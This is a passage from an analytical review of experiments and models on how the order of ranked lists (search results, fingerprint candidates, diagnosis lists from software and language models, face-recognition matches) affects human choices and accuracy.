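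A more accurate ranking makes the star less likely to be far down the list, so the window shrinks or stays the same. The table applies the rule to this example at two noise levels in the Plackett–Luce model.

| Noise in the ranking | Star ranked first | Search window | Employer picks a busy candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 3 | 37% | 4 places | 79% |
| β = 2 | 58% | 2 places | 65% |

Greater accuracy moves the star, who is usually busy, nearer the top. With the window fixed at four places, this would have raised the share of busy picks to 81%. But greater accuracy also leads the employer to stop searching sooner, so she finds a busy candidate less often.

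For an employer who prefers free candidates, both forces work in the same direction. The candidates near the top are more likely to be busy, and she looks past fewer of them. Donahue, Immorlica and Lucier prove that greater accuracy then always raises the chance that she picks someone who already has a job. This could mean fewer interviews for the unemployed, so a better ranking can have a worse social outcome. However, the model includes only who is picked, not what an interview is worth to each candidate. An employed candidate might, for example, use the offer to negotiate higher pay.

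Greater accuracy can also make the employer pick lower-ranked candidates more often. Suppose busy candidates never accept, so she takes the highest-ranked free one. When accuracy improves from β = 3 to β = 2, the top candidate is busy 45% of the time instead of 36%, because the top candidate is more often the star. She still gets the star more often, in 23% of cases instead of 16%. In the model, an employer who follows the rule always gains on average from a more accurate ranking.

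How strongly being busy signals that a candidate is the star depends on what other employers do. In a simulation where the others also hunted for busy candidates, the star was free only about 25% of the time, while the other candidates were free about 90% of the time. Being busy was then stronger evidence that a candidate was the star, and the best window grew to about five places. Each employer therefore had reason to rely more on the others' past choices and less on the ranking.

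### Telling bias from inference

The share of people who pick the top option cannot show whether they are biased. In Ma's model, a better ranking raises that share among perfectly rational users, while in the hiring model a better ranking can lower it. Researchers need observations for which anchoring and inference predict different choices.

One test compares the person's success rate with the rates she and the algorithm would each achieve alone. If she knows how accurate both are, she could always adopt the better ranking, so sensible inference should never leave her below both rates. The anchored doctor fails this test, with a success rate of 55.2%, compared with 66.5% for either the doctor or the algorithm alone. The test requires unaided answers from comparable people and a record of the algorithm's first choices. A failure would not prove anchoring, since the person might be saving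 effort or might have been misinformed about the algorithm's accuracy. Telling people the true accuracy and making every option equally easy to examine would rule out those explanations.

People can also infer the quality of the remaining results from those they have already seen. If someone stops after excellent results and after very poor ones, but carries on after mediocre ones, she is probably learning about the rest of the page. Ma points out that standard models of clicking cannot produce this pattern, because in them a better result can only make stopping more likely. Ma also trained a ranking on how far down the page people searched on Baidu, a Chinese search engine. It matched expert judgements better than comparable rankings trained on clicks. This suggests that Ma's model is useful for ranking, but it is weaker evidence that people reason as the model assumes.

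A researcher can test whether a recommendation acts as a default by adding it where people already have the information behind it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies such a change in Kentucky. Judges setting bail there could already hear an algorithm's estimate of each defendant's risk. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation not to require money from defendants at low or moderate risk, while the risk calculation stayed the same. If the recommendation only conveyed risk, judges' decisions should not have changed.

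Decisions not to require money rose by about 50% in the low- and moderate-risk cases, relative to high-risk ones. The law had also made discussion of the risk estimate compulsory. Albright calculates that judges had previously used the estimate in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this change, the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off. Albright's explanation is that it protected judges from blame if a released defendant reoffended. But judges also learned from it what the legislature wanted, and some may have complied for that reason.

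The cleanest test for ranked lists is to randomise the order and tell people so, because anyone who was relying on the order for information then has no reason to favour the top. In *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings*, Fong, Natan and Pantle (2024) had people search for products with a hidden attribute. Some were told that the order was random, some saw a random order without being told, and others saw an order that generally put better products first. The comparison showed that people favour high positions both because they expect better products there and because lower positions take more effort to search. Fong and colleagues attribute any preference that survives disclosure to effort, but anchoring to an order known to be random would produce the same behaviour.

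Randomising the order without telling people does not separate these causes. When Fong and colleagues secretly replaced the informative order with a random one, participants kept favouring the top for several rounds. The distinction matters for predicting harm because people can unlearn a belief about a ranking, but searching still takes effort. For a platform that began to put the worst products in the top two places, the estimated loss to consumers was 3.3% when search costs were estimated without allowing for learning, and 0.84% when learning was included.

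## Experiments that reorder search results

In the models in the last section, the displayed order can change a person's choice, but measuring how large the effect is in practice takes experiments. Experimenters have put a real page of search results in the wrong order and recorded what people click. Every result is still on the page, so any change in clicks is caused by the order rather than by a missing option.

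### Swapping and reversing Google's results

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, gave Cornell undergraduates ten questions to answer with Google. Five asked for a particular web page, such as the homepage of Michael Jordan the statistician, and five asked for a fact, such as where New York's tallest mountain is. The students typed their own queries, and a program altered Google's results before showing them. One group saw the original order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw all the results (usually ten) in reverse. An eye tracker recorded where the students looked. Other people later judged how relevant each result appeared from its title and short description.

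The experiment had only 22 students, and the eye tracker produced usable data for 16 of them. None of the 22 said afterwards that they had suspected any manipulation.

Reversing the list of ten results moved the average clicked position from 2.66 to 4.03. If the students had clicked the same pages as before, the average would have moved to about 8.3, so the actual shift was only about a quarter of that size. They also clicked less, 0.64 times per query instead of 0.80.

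People clicked somewhat worse pages when the results were reversed. The judges gave the clicked results an average rank of 2.10 in the original order and 2.45 in the reversed one (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*). The gap looks small partly because the judges could give several results the same rank.

Students looked at the reversed results for an average of 10.9 seconds, compared with 6.5 seconds for the normal ones, according to the Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell U Study Reveals Students Trust in Google* (2007). *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007), a companion paper by the same group, found that students who saw degraded rankings examined them more closely but still succeeded less often.

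### Not looking, or looking and preferring the higher result

A result low on the page can lose clicks because people never look at it, or because they look at it and still prefer something higher up:

P(click) = P(look) × P(click, given a look)

A ranking error can in effect exclude an option that is still on the page by placing it where nobody looks. If people look at the option but pass over it, the order has instead affected their preference, as in the anchoring models.

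Students looked at the top two results almost equally often, so clicks on these two can be used to study preference separately from whether students looked at a result. The table is based on counts published by Joachims and colleagues and covers the searches in which a student clicked exactly one of the two.

| Judges' view of the two results | Google's order: clicked upper / lower | Swapped order: clicked upper / lower | Share clicking upper, both groups |
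|---|---|---|---|
| Upper is more relevant | 19 / 1 | 15 / 1 | 94% |
| Equally relevant | 9 / 1 | 11 / 3 | 83% |
| Lower is more relevant | 5 / 2 | 10 / 7 | 63% |

If position made no difference, the middle row would be close to 50% and the bottom row about 6%. Within each group, the difference between the top and bottom rows was statistically significant (p = 0.003). However, that test treats every search as independent, and all of the searches came from a few students.

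The 2005 paper concluded that the students had substantial trust in Google. The 2007 version concluded only that position influenced clicks and offered trust as a conjecture.

Google usually puts better results first, so trusting the order could have been reasonable. Among the top two results, however, the first was more relevant in only 60% of the pairs where the judges saw a difference (72 of 120). When two judges each had a preference between two results, they agreed 82.5% of the time. A student would therefore probably have learned more from reading both descriptions than from the order, although the 82.5% covers all pairs of results and the top two may have been harder to tell apart.

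Many students may not have read both of the top two results before they clicked. In an earlier phase of the study, 29 students saw results in Google's normal order. When they clicked the first result, the eye tracker had recorded a look at the second in only 57% of cases. The tracker missed some looks, since it recorded a look at the first result in only 91% of these cases. The two results received similar attention overall, but students often looked at the second after clicking the first, or during a search in which they clicked something else. The top-two comparison therefore does not fully separate attention from preference.

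People who click a result before reading the rest may be satisficing, which means taking the first option that seems good enough. Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008), in *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, thought satisficing fitted their results better than trust did. They had 30 science undergraduates in Dublin answer computing questions with an imitation of Google that reversed some of the lists. The result Google ranked first received 70% of first clicks when it was at the top of the list and 10% when it was at the bottom. The result Google ranked tenth received 41% at the top and 2% at the bottom. Fourteen other students ranked the same results in shuffled order, and their average ranking closely matched Google's, so people who compared the results could see the differences in quality.

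Keane and colleagues also cite earlier work that found the same bias in plain text lists, where trust in a search engine should matter less. But the two explanations can both be true. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) suggests that people click high results to save effort and may also take a high rank as a sign that the source is trustworthy.

### Moving the best result down the page

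In *An Eye Tracking Study of the Effect of Target Rank*, Guan and Cutrell (2007) put the best result in six different positions, rather than reversing the list, which moves nearly every result at once. Eighteen people each did 12 searches with fixed queries, six to find a particular website and six to find a fact. The table shows the percentage of people who looked at the best result and the percentage who clicked it when they first saw the page.

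| Position of best result | Website: looked | Website: clicked | Fact: looked | Fact: clicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 78% | 94% | 89% |
| 2 | 89% | 83% | 94% | 33% |
| 4 | 72% | 39% | 89% | 17% |
| 5 | 56% | 33% | 44% | 17% |
| 7 | 56% | 33% | 39% | 6% |
| 8 | 56% | 22% | 22% | 0% |

When people were searching for a fact, moving the best result from first place to fourth reduced the share who clicked it from 89% to 17%, but barely changed the share who looked at it. In fourth place, 16 of the 18 people looked at it, but only three clicked it. In eighth place, only four people looked at it and none clicked it.

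People did better when they were searching for a website. When the best result was in fifth or seventh place, ten people looked at it and six clicked it. A website's name is often enough to identify it, whereas a short description may not show whether a page contains a particular fact. The order seems to matter most when people find it hard to judge the options themselves, which is also when relying on it makes the most sense. Guan and Cutrell suggest that people searching for facts trusted the search engine more or examined the top results less critically.

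Each percentage comes from only 18 people, so one person accounts for about six points. The drop from 89% to 33% between first and second place is too large to dismiss because of the small sample, but the smaller differences further down the table mean little.

A wrong click also did these people little harm, because they could go back and try again. When the best result was in fourth place or lower, they clicked the first result 46% of the time, but a search ended only once they had reached the right page, so a bad ranking mainly slowed them down. The figures therefore describe what people try first. Someone booking a hotel or choosing a treatment might read further down the list before committing, and would also lose more by choosing badly.

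### A replication with a different result

Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski (2018), in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated the Cornell experiment in Germany with 25 students and new questions. They used the same three result orders, but the students saw prepared pages instead of typing their own queries and had at most three minutes per question.

The effect on viewing was similar. Students spent an average of 37.6 seconds on a reversed page and 16.5 seconds on a normal one. Google's top result received about 80% of first clicks in its usual place, about 55% when it was second and about 50% when it was last. In Dublin, it had received only 10% when it was last.

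Schultheiß and colleagues then found that position was a better predictor than relevance of what students looked at, but a much worse predictor of what they clicked. They concluded that the students chose mainly by relevance, contrary to Pan and colleagues' finding.

The two studies measured relevance differently, however. The German students rated the results themselves, right after each search. A student who had just found the answer on a page would probably rate that result highly, so clicking may have created some of the link between relevance and clicks. Schultheiß and colleagues see this method as an advantage over using outside judges, and it does capture what each student found relevant. But ratings made before the search, or by people who had not done it, would be better evidence that relevance caused the clicks.

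The students were also unusual, since most studied library and information management or a related subject and may have had lessons on web searching. We cannot tell from the results whether people had come to trust Google less over the decade, because the experiments differed in so many ways.

The click shares also hint that students were satisficing, meaning that they stopped at the first good enough result. The share for Google's top result fell by about 25 percentage points when it was moved to second place, but only about five more when it was moved to last. In the swapped list, the result above it was Google's second-ranked result, which was often good enough. In the reversed list, the weakest results on the page came first, so students had more reason to keep reading. The pattern may be a coincidence, since each group had only about eight students.

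All these pages were simpler than most real ones. Joachims and colleagues removed the advertisements, and Schultheiß and colleagues also removed the news, pictures and videos that Google had begun to mix in with its links. These additions change where people look, so the click shares for each position may not apply to a modern results page.

### Rankings that favour one candidate

The experiments described so far asked people to find a correct answer. In experiments published in 2015 and reprinted in Epstein's (2023) testimony to the US Senate, Epstein and Robertson tested whether the order of search results could change how people vote, a choice with no correct answer. The search results were evidence about the two candidates rather than a list of options to choose from.

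In the researchers' largest US experiment, 2,100 people considered the 2010 contest for prime minister of Australia between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. Most knew little about either candidate. They read short biographies and said how they would vote. They then had up to 15 minutes to use a mock search engine, which offered 30 real results on five pages, and voted again. One group saw the results ordered from most favourable to Gillard to most favourable to Abbott. A second group saw the opposite order, and a third saw an order that favoured neither candidate. To disguise the bias, the researchers swapped the third result with the 28th.

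Their main measure, vote manipulation power, is

(x′ − x) / x

where x is the number of people in the two biased groups who supported the favoured candidate before the search, and x′ is the number afterwards. It came to 37.1%. This does not mean that 37% of people changed their vote. Support for the favoured candidate rose from 701 to 961 of the 1,400 people in those groups, or from 50% to 69%, a net gain of 19 people in every 100.

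After the search, 70% of people whose ranking favoured Gillard supported her, compared with 54% of those with the neutral ranking and 33% of those whose ranking favoured Abbott. Epstein and Robertson assigned people to the three groups at random and gave every group access to the same pages, so this is good evidence that the order of the results caused the difference in support. About 91% of people showed no sign of noticing the bias.

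Three earlier laboratory experiments, each with 102 people, produced less reliable figures of 48.4%, 63.3% and 36.7%. In the first, Gillard's support rose from 8 people to 22 in the group whose ranking favoured her, but Abbott's rose only from 23 to 24 in the group whose ranking favoured him. Only 8 of the 34 people in Gillard's group supported her at the start, compared with 17 of 34 in the neutral group, so part of her gain may have been a return to a more typical level.

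Epstein, Robertson and colleagues found the effect again in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017), using experiments with 3,600 people in all. Biased rankings about the 2015 British election shifted voting preferences by 39.0%. A warning that the page was biased reduced the shift to 22.1%, and also labelling each result with the candidate it favoured reduced it to 13.8%. Without a warning, people who noticed the bias shifted more than those who didn't (67.9% compared with 36.8%). Those who noticed were not a random group, so noticing the bias may not have caused the larger shift, but it did not protect them.

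Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, used the same method to test three other topics on people without strong views about them. The figures were 25.0% for whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for whether people are born gay. *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)* reports a figure of 51.5% from an experiment that changed the order of videos about two candidates.

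Voters in a real election usually know more about the candidates than the participants did, and they have other sources of information. In Epstein and Robertson's experiment with 2,100 people, the figure was 19.3% among those who said they were familiar with the candidates and 38.7% among those who were not. The participants' votes also had no consequences, and they cast them immediately after reading, so the experiments do not show how long the change would last.

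A separate group of researchers has questioned whether the order itself changes people's opinions. In Epstein and Robertson's design, at least five of the six results on the first page favoured the same candidate, and people spent most of their time on that page. People may have given more weight to higher results, or they may have weighed everything they read equally but read more that favoured one side.

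Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, tested whether the order of search results changes people's attitudes. They recruited people with mild views on five debated topics, such as whether zoos should exist, and published their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any data. Each person saw ten results, with equal numbers for and against, in an order that favoured one side to one of three degrees. Most people changed their attitude after reading, but the amount of change did not depend on the order. An unplanned analysis suggested that people moved towards the majority view among the results they examined.

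This result cannot rule out a small order effect, but it suggests that biased rankings change opinions mainly by determining which pages people read. This would also explain why the 2017 experiments prevented the shift completely only when they alternated the results. Each page of results then contained three for each candidate, so people who stopped after the first page still saw both sides equally.

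## Experiments with experts: fingerprint candidates and diagnosis lists

Forensic laboratories, passport offices and hospitals use software that ranks candidates for an expert to examine. These experts have more training than most of the web searchers in the last section, and their mistakes are more serious than clicking a poor search result, since they can put the wrong person in prison or leave an illness untreated. Researchers have tested how errors in these lists affect the experts' decisions.

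### Moving the true match down a fingerprint list

When police find a fingerprint at a crime scene, an Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS) searches a database and lists the most similar prints, starting with the closest. A human examiner then decides whether any match. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested whether the order of the list affects that decision. Their 23 examiners all did casework and were qualified to testify as experts. None knew about the study, because the test lists arrived among their normal cases.

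Dror and Wertheim took 160 crime-scene prints of medium or low quality and searched for each one in a database of just over 3,000 people, which produced lists of 10 or 20 candidates. They put the true match into about half of the lists, in one of four places: first, near the top (second or third), low (eighth or 15th) or last. Different examiners saw the same match in different places, so the difficulty of the print could not explain an effect of position. Examiners had to judge every candidate as a match, a non-match or inconclusive, even after they had found a match. Each examiner made 2,400 comparisons. Of the 55,200 comparisons in total, 1,832 involved a true match.

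The examiners failed to identify 27.4% of the true matches, either by ruling them out or by calling them inconclusive.

| Place of the true match | Matches missed |
|---|---|
| First | 26.2% |
| Near the top | 28.3% |
| Low | 31.3% |
| Last | 26.3% |

The differences between places in the list were not statistically significant (p = 0.336). They also showed no steady trend, since examiners did as well with a match in last place as with one in first. The experiment could have failed to detect a real difference of a few points, but that would be small compared with a miss rate of more than one in four. It would also be much smaller than the fall in clicks among web searchers, who could stop reading whenever they liked.

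The examiners spent longer on a match in first place than on the same match anywhere else, and they made fewer errors on comparisons that took longer. Dror and Wertheim therefore modelled errors using both position and time, and found that the two interacted (p = 0.007). The table gives the miss rates calculated from their coefficients, assuming that they measured time in seconds, as the size of the coefficients suggests.

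| Time spent on the comparison | Match in first place | Match anywhere else |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 48% | 65% |
| 1 minute | 34% | 39% |
| 5 minutes | 24% | 20% |

Dror and Wertheim's coefficients imply that the effect of position reverses when examiners take longer, although they describe it as shrinking. Examiners miss fewer of the matches listed first than of those listed elsewhere when a comparison takes less than about 130 seconds, and more when it takes longer.

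This interaction is weaker evidence than the first table because the examiners chose how long to look. They usually took their time over the first candidate, so a match they judged there in ten seconds was probably unusually clear. They hurried more lower down the list, so their quick decisions there would have included harder matches, while their slow ones may have been mostly about prints that already looked promising. The modelled miss rates could therefore differ between positions, in both directions, even if position never changed a verdict.

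The report's abstract states that examiners were "affected by the position especially for lower comparison time". The word "especially" suggests that position had a general effect, which was stronger in quick comparisons, but the experiment found no general effect on missed matches.

### False identifications near the top

Examiners also declared a match with the wrong person in 49 of the 55,200 comparisons, mostly with candidates in the first two places. Many of these errors may have been accidental clicks, because in 37 cases the examiner had declared more than one match on the same list, although examiners know that a list cannot contain two. The other 12 errors were also concentrated near the top, but when only these were counted, the link with position was statistically significant only for the lists of ten.

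The clustering does not show that a high position causes false identifications. AFIS had ranked the prints by similarity, and Dror and Wertheim moved only the true match in this experiment. The wrong candidates in the first two places therefore tended to look more like the crime-scene print than those further down, and examiners might have mistaken them for matches wherever they appeared in the list.

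Dror and Wertheim reject this explanation because some errors occurred on lists that contained the true match, which they consider the most similar print. But an examiner who judges the candidates one at a time can accept a close lookalike before seeing the true match.

They also point out that on lists of 20 there were four such errors, and in all four the true match was below the wrong print chosen. That is almost inevitable, because if the wrong print is first, the match must be below it, and if the wrong print is second, three of the four places where the match could be are below it. Removing the possible slips from the data also removes all four errors.

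### Changing the order and the scores

Two more experiments of about the same size used new prints. In the second experiment, Dror and Wertheim reordered some of the lists and changed some of the similarity scores AFIS gives each candidate. Examiners' odds of missing a match were about 47% higher on the reordered lists (p = 0.004). Spreading the scores further apart made no significant difference (p = 0.186).

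However, reordering also changed the score shown with the true match, from an average of 2,936 on lists in their original order to 1,539 on reordered ones. Examiners were less likely to miss a match with a high score, especially when they decided quickly, so they may have been responding to the score instead of the order. Dror and Wertheim themselves suggest that examiners tended to defer to the score. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract, where they describe the examiners as "unaffected by the scores".

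The third experiment varied the place of the match, the order of the list and the scores together. Examiners missed 15.6% of the matches, and neither the place of the match (p = 0.884) nor the reordering (p = 0.568) had a significant overall effect. Unlike in the first experiment, examiners did not spend significantly longer on a match in first place.

The three experiments therefore give no consistent evidence that a match's position in the list makes trained examiners miss it when they have to check every candidate. The order could matter more in laboratories that let examiners stop after the first match, because an examiner who made a false identification near the top would not reach the true match further down.

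### When the correct diagnosis is missing from the list

Fingerprint examiners can only accept or reject the candidates that the software shows them. Doctors who receive a list of possible diagnoses can also write down one that is not on it, so they can still choose the correct diagnosis when the list omits it.

The clearest test of such an omission used a list with no ranking. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues asked 90 medical students to diagnose six simulated patients with breathlessness. Some students received an alphabetical list of 17 possible diagnoses. One version included the correct diagnoses for the first three patients, and the other included those for the last three. Each patient's correct diagnosis was therefore on the list for some students and missing for others, and both groups knew that it might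 be missing.

Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, tested ranked lists from software that interviews patients and suggests ten diagnoses. They gave 22 doctors in Japan written histories of 16 real patients, and half of the doctors also saw the software's list. The researchers chose the patients so that the list included the correct diagnosis for eight of them. The doctors had two minutes per patient and could name up to three diagnoses.

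| Experiment | Correct diagnosis on the list? | Right with the list | Right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kämmer and colleagues | Yes | 75% | 49% |
| Kämmer and colleagues | No | 43% | 49% |
| Harada and colleagues | Yes | 84.1% | 72.7% |
| Harada and colleagues | No | 30.7% | 38.6% |

In both experiments the list helped when it contained the correct diagnosis and seemed to harm when it did not. Only the gain of 26 points in the first row was statistically significant. Over all 16 patients, the doctors in Japan were right 57.4% of the time with the list and 56.3% without it, so the gains and losses almost cancelled out. (The published subgroup counts for doctors without the list add up to one correct answer fewer than their total, which makes no difference to the conclusion.)

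If these estimates are accurate, the students would benefit on average from a list that contained the correct diagnosis at least 20% of the time, while the doctors would need one that contained it a little over 40% of the time. *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients*, an observational study of the software that Harada and colleagues tested, found that only 50% of the software's lists contained the correct diagnosis in actual use. At that rate, the doctors would benefit only slightly.

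The students' losses were small because they could give a diagnosis that wasn't on the list, and they still found the correct one 43% of the time when the list omitted it. Kämmer and colleagues also asked them to write down every diagnosis they considered. These included the correct one in 89% of cases when it was on the list and 66% when it was not. Another group, who wrote down their ideas without seeing a list, thought of it in 69% of cases. The list therefore worked mainly as a reminder, and leaving the correct diagnosis off hardly stopped students from thinking of it.

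The group with only the writing task is arguably a fairer baseline for the final diagnosis too, because the table's no-list group did not have to write down alternatives. Students with only the writing task were right 53% of the time. Accuracy was 22 percentage points higher than this with a complete list and ten points lower with an incomplete one.

Directly comparing patients whose correct diagnosis was on the software's list with those whose diagnosis was missing overstates the harm of an omission. Doctors who saw the lists did 53 points worse when the correct diagnosis was missing, but doctors who never saw a list also did 34 points worse with the same patients. The software had failed on patients who were also hard for people to diagnose. Such shared errors weaken the theoretical case for a shortlist.

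### A better list does not always mean a better first choice

Large language models can produce more complete lists than older diagnostic software, but a doctor still has to pick the right item. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested AMIE, a medical language model from Google, on 302 difficult published cases. Two clinicians worked on each case. Both first listed up to ten diagnoses unaided, then revised their lists, one with AMIE and the other with search engines and standard medical references. Those with AMIE usually began by asking it for its ten most likely diagnoses, and could then ask further questions.

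| | Correct diagnosis listed first | Correct diagnosis anywhere in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians unaided | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Clinicians with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Clinicians with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

AMIE had a clear advantage over search in getting the correct diagnosis onto the clinician's list, but almost none in getting it into first place. Most of the extra correct diagnoses must have been lower on the list. They can still be useful there, because a doctor may order a test for a diagnosis in fourth place. But a study that measures only whether the correct diagnosis is on the final list may overstate how much the software improves a single final choice.

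AMIE alone also did better on both measures than the clinicians who used it, so there was no complementarity. Interviews with the clinicians suggested that they tended to stick to their first ideas.

After using AMIE, clinicians added the correct diagnosis in 73 cases and dropped it in 11. Those who used search added it in 37 and dropped it in 12. The similar number of dropped diagnoses suggests that AMIE was no more misleading than ordinary references, or that people sometimes drop a correct answer when they reconsider it. McDuff and colleagues did not separate these results by whether AMIE's list was right, so they don't show whether omissions from the list led clinicians to drop correct diagnoses.

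### Following a wrong first diagnosis

A list that contains the correct diagnosis can still mislead if a wrong one is ranked first. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without GPT-4, and the others saw one of three kinds of output from it: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

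The correct diagnosis was on the list in 80% of cases and first in 65%. Radiologists who saw the list were right only 2.5 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points.

When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. When the model gave one wrong diagnosis without real reasoning, they agreed with it only 25% to 31% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of others.

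These percentages do not measure how many radiologists the list misled, because some would have chosen the same wrong diagnoses without it. The first item on the list was wrong in seven of the 20 cases and the single diagnosis in five. Since the two formats were wrong in partly different cases, the wrong diagnoses on the list may also have been more tempting.

Spitzer and colleagues also made the comparison using only cases where the three outputs were all right or all wrong. In those cases, radiologists with the list did about as well as those with the reasoning (95.8% and 94.0%). The list's poor overall result may therefore be due more to the quality of GPT-4's answers in that format than to how people respond to a list.

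To measure how far a wrong suggestion misleads people, researchers need to know how often those people would have made the same mistake without seeing it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. In a random selection of these, the doctors saw a changing list of possible diagnoses from an assistant based on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The assistant also produced suggestions during the other consultations, but the doctors could not see them, which makes this comparison possible.

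When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis agreed with it 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden. On these estimates, about 70% of the agreement with wrong suggestions would have happened even with the suggestion hidden. The 17-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but it is large enough to be a concern.

The assistant still helped overall. Doctors included the correct diagnosis among up to three answers 74.6% of the time with it and 62.3% without it. As with AMIE, the evidence that it improved their first answer was weaker (57.0% correct with it and 47.8% without it, p = 0.08). One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant. The doctors without it also could not use any other reference, which they might do in real practice.

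AMIE, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are older models. Newer models should leave out the correct diagnosis less often, which would raise the average benefit of a list. We can't tell from these experiments whether doctors will check a list less carefully once it is usually right.

### Who commits first

A doctor who has already settled on a diagnosis may be less open to a list, whether it is right or wrong. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, a trial with 297 family doctors and nine simulated patients, tested showing a list at two different points. Some doctors saw possible diagnoses before they began to gather information. Others gave their own diagnosis first and then saw the alternatives they could not yet rule out. The early list raised accuracy by six percentage points, but the late one produced no significant gain.

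Researchers usually measure a list's effect by first recording each doctor's unaided answer. This shows what the doctor thought before seeing the list, but it also gives the doctor a position to defend. AMIE's clinicians all worked in this order, so their results may understate both the benefit of a good list and the harm of a bad one for doctors who see the list from the start.

The doctor's first idea can affect what the software shows. In *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses*, Berner, Maisiak and colleagues studied 70 trainee doctors who used Quick Medical Reference, an older diagnostic program, on four difficult cases each. The trainees wrote down their diagnoses, used the program however they liked and then revised their answers. Whether they changed their minds was related to whether the correct diagnosis was among the first ten on the screen.

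The study cannot show how much of this was an order effect, because trainees who already had the correct diagnosis in mind were also more likely to get the program to display it prominently. They probably asked better questions or entered more relevant symptoms, so a high position on the screen was partly a result of good judgement.

### Candidate lists of faces

Passport offices use face-recognition software to check whether an applicant already has a passport under another name. The software compares the new photograph with those on file and shows staff the closest matches. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) built a test from real Australian passport photographs. Each list showed eight candidates from a database of more than a million images. Half the lists included an older photograph of the applicant, and participants had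 to find it or decide it was absent.

| Group | People | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |
| Passport review staff | 24 | 48.1% |
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |

Review staff used the same kind of software in their daily work but did no better than untrained people. Someone who answered "absent" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than either group, but would never have caught a fraud. The test was harder than some office work because it allowed only 18 seconds per list. It was also unrealistic because half of the lists contained a match, whereas White and colleagues cite an estimate that only about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. Laboratory studies suggest that people overlook rare targets more often.

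The test shows how hard the final choice can be when the shortlist includes the matching photograph. It does not measure order effects, because the candidates appeared in random order. In an earlier benchmark, the same software put a matching photograph among its first eight results about 90% of the time. White and colleagues estimate that human errors would roughly halve such a figure in practice, under conditions like those of their test.

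Part of the difficulty comes from how the software chooses the other candidates. In the theoretical models, the best option is easier to recognise beside a weak rival. But software that ranks by similarity surrounds the right face with the faces most easily confused with it, and a larger database contains closer lookalikes. Dror and Wertheim describe the same problem with fingerprints, attributing a wrong identification in the Madrid bombing case partly to AFIS's ability to find a remarkably similar print among tens of millions. Their own experiments used a database of only about 3,000 people, so the low rate of false identifications they found may not apply to national searches.

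### Does expertise protect people from a bad list?

The seven specialist examiners did much better than the review staff, so some people can handle these lists well. They did better mainly because they chose the wrong face less often. When the right face was on the list, they were about as likely as everyone else to say it was absent. The fingerprint examiners showed a similar pattern, making very few false identifications but missing many matches. Forensic experts may learn to be cautious about declaring a match, which protects innocent people but does not help the experts find the right candidate.

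In medicine, experience seems to reduce the influence of wrong advice but not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggestion supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

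| Experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a test with a reliable system would not have shown the difference between them. Even the most experienced group's accuracy fell by 37 percentage points when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists saw only one suggestion at a time, and a single suggestion may influence a decision more than one item in a list of ten does.

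The evidence on experience is more limited for lists. Harada and colleagues counted how often a doctor's answers consisted entirely of wrong diagnoses from the software's list. This happened in 25.0% of cases for doctors in their first two years, 12.5% for those in specialist training and 9.4% for fully trained doctors. But less experienced doctors also make more mistakes without a list, and some of their mistakes would have matched the software's suggestions by coincidence. A comparison with hidden suggestions, as in the Spanish experiment, would have shown how many.

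Experts also have less to gain from a good list. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 doctors saw a language model's ten suggested diagnoses for patients with rare blood diseases. The less experienced doctors improved, but the blood specialists did not improve significantly. When the correct diagnosis was missing from the list, doctors often failed to improve or did worse. Each doctor answered before and after seeing the list, with no comparison group, so some of the changes may come from looking at the case a second time.

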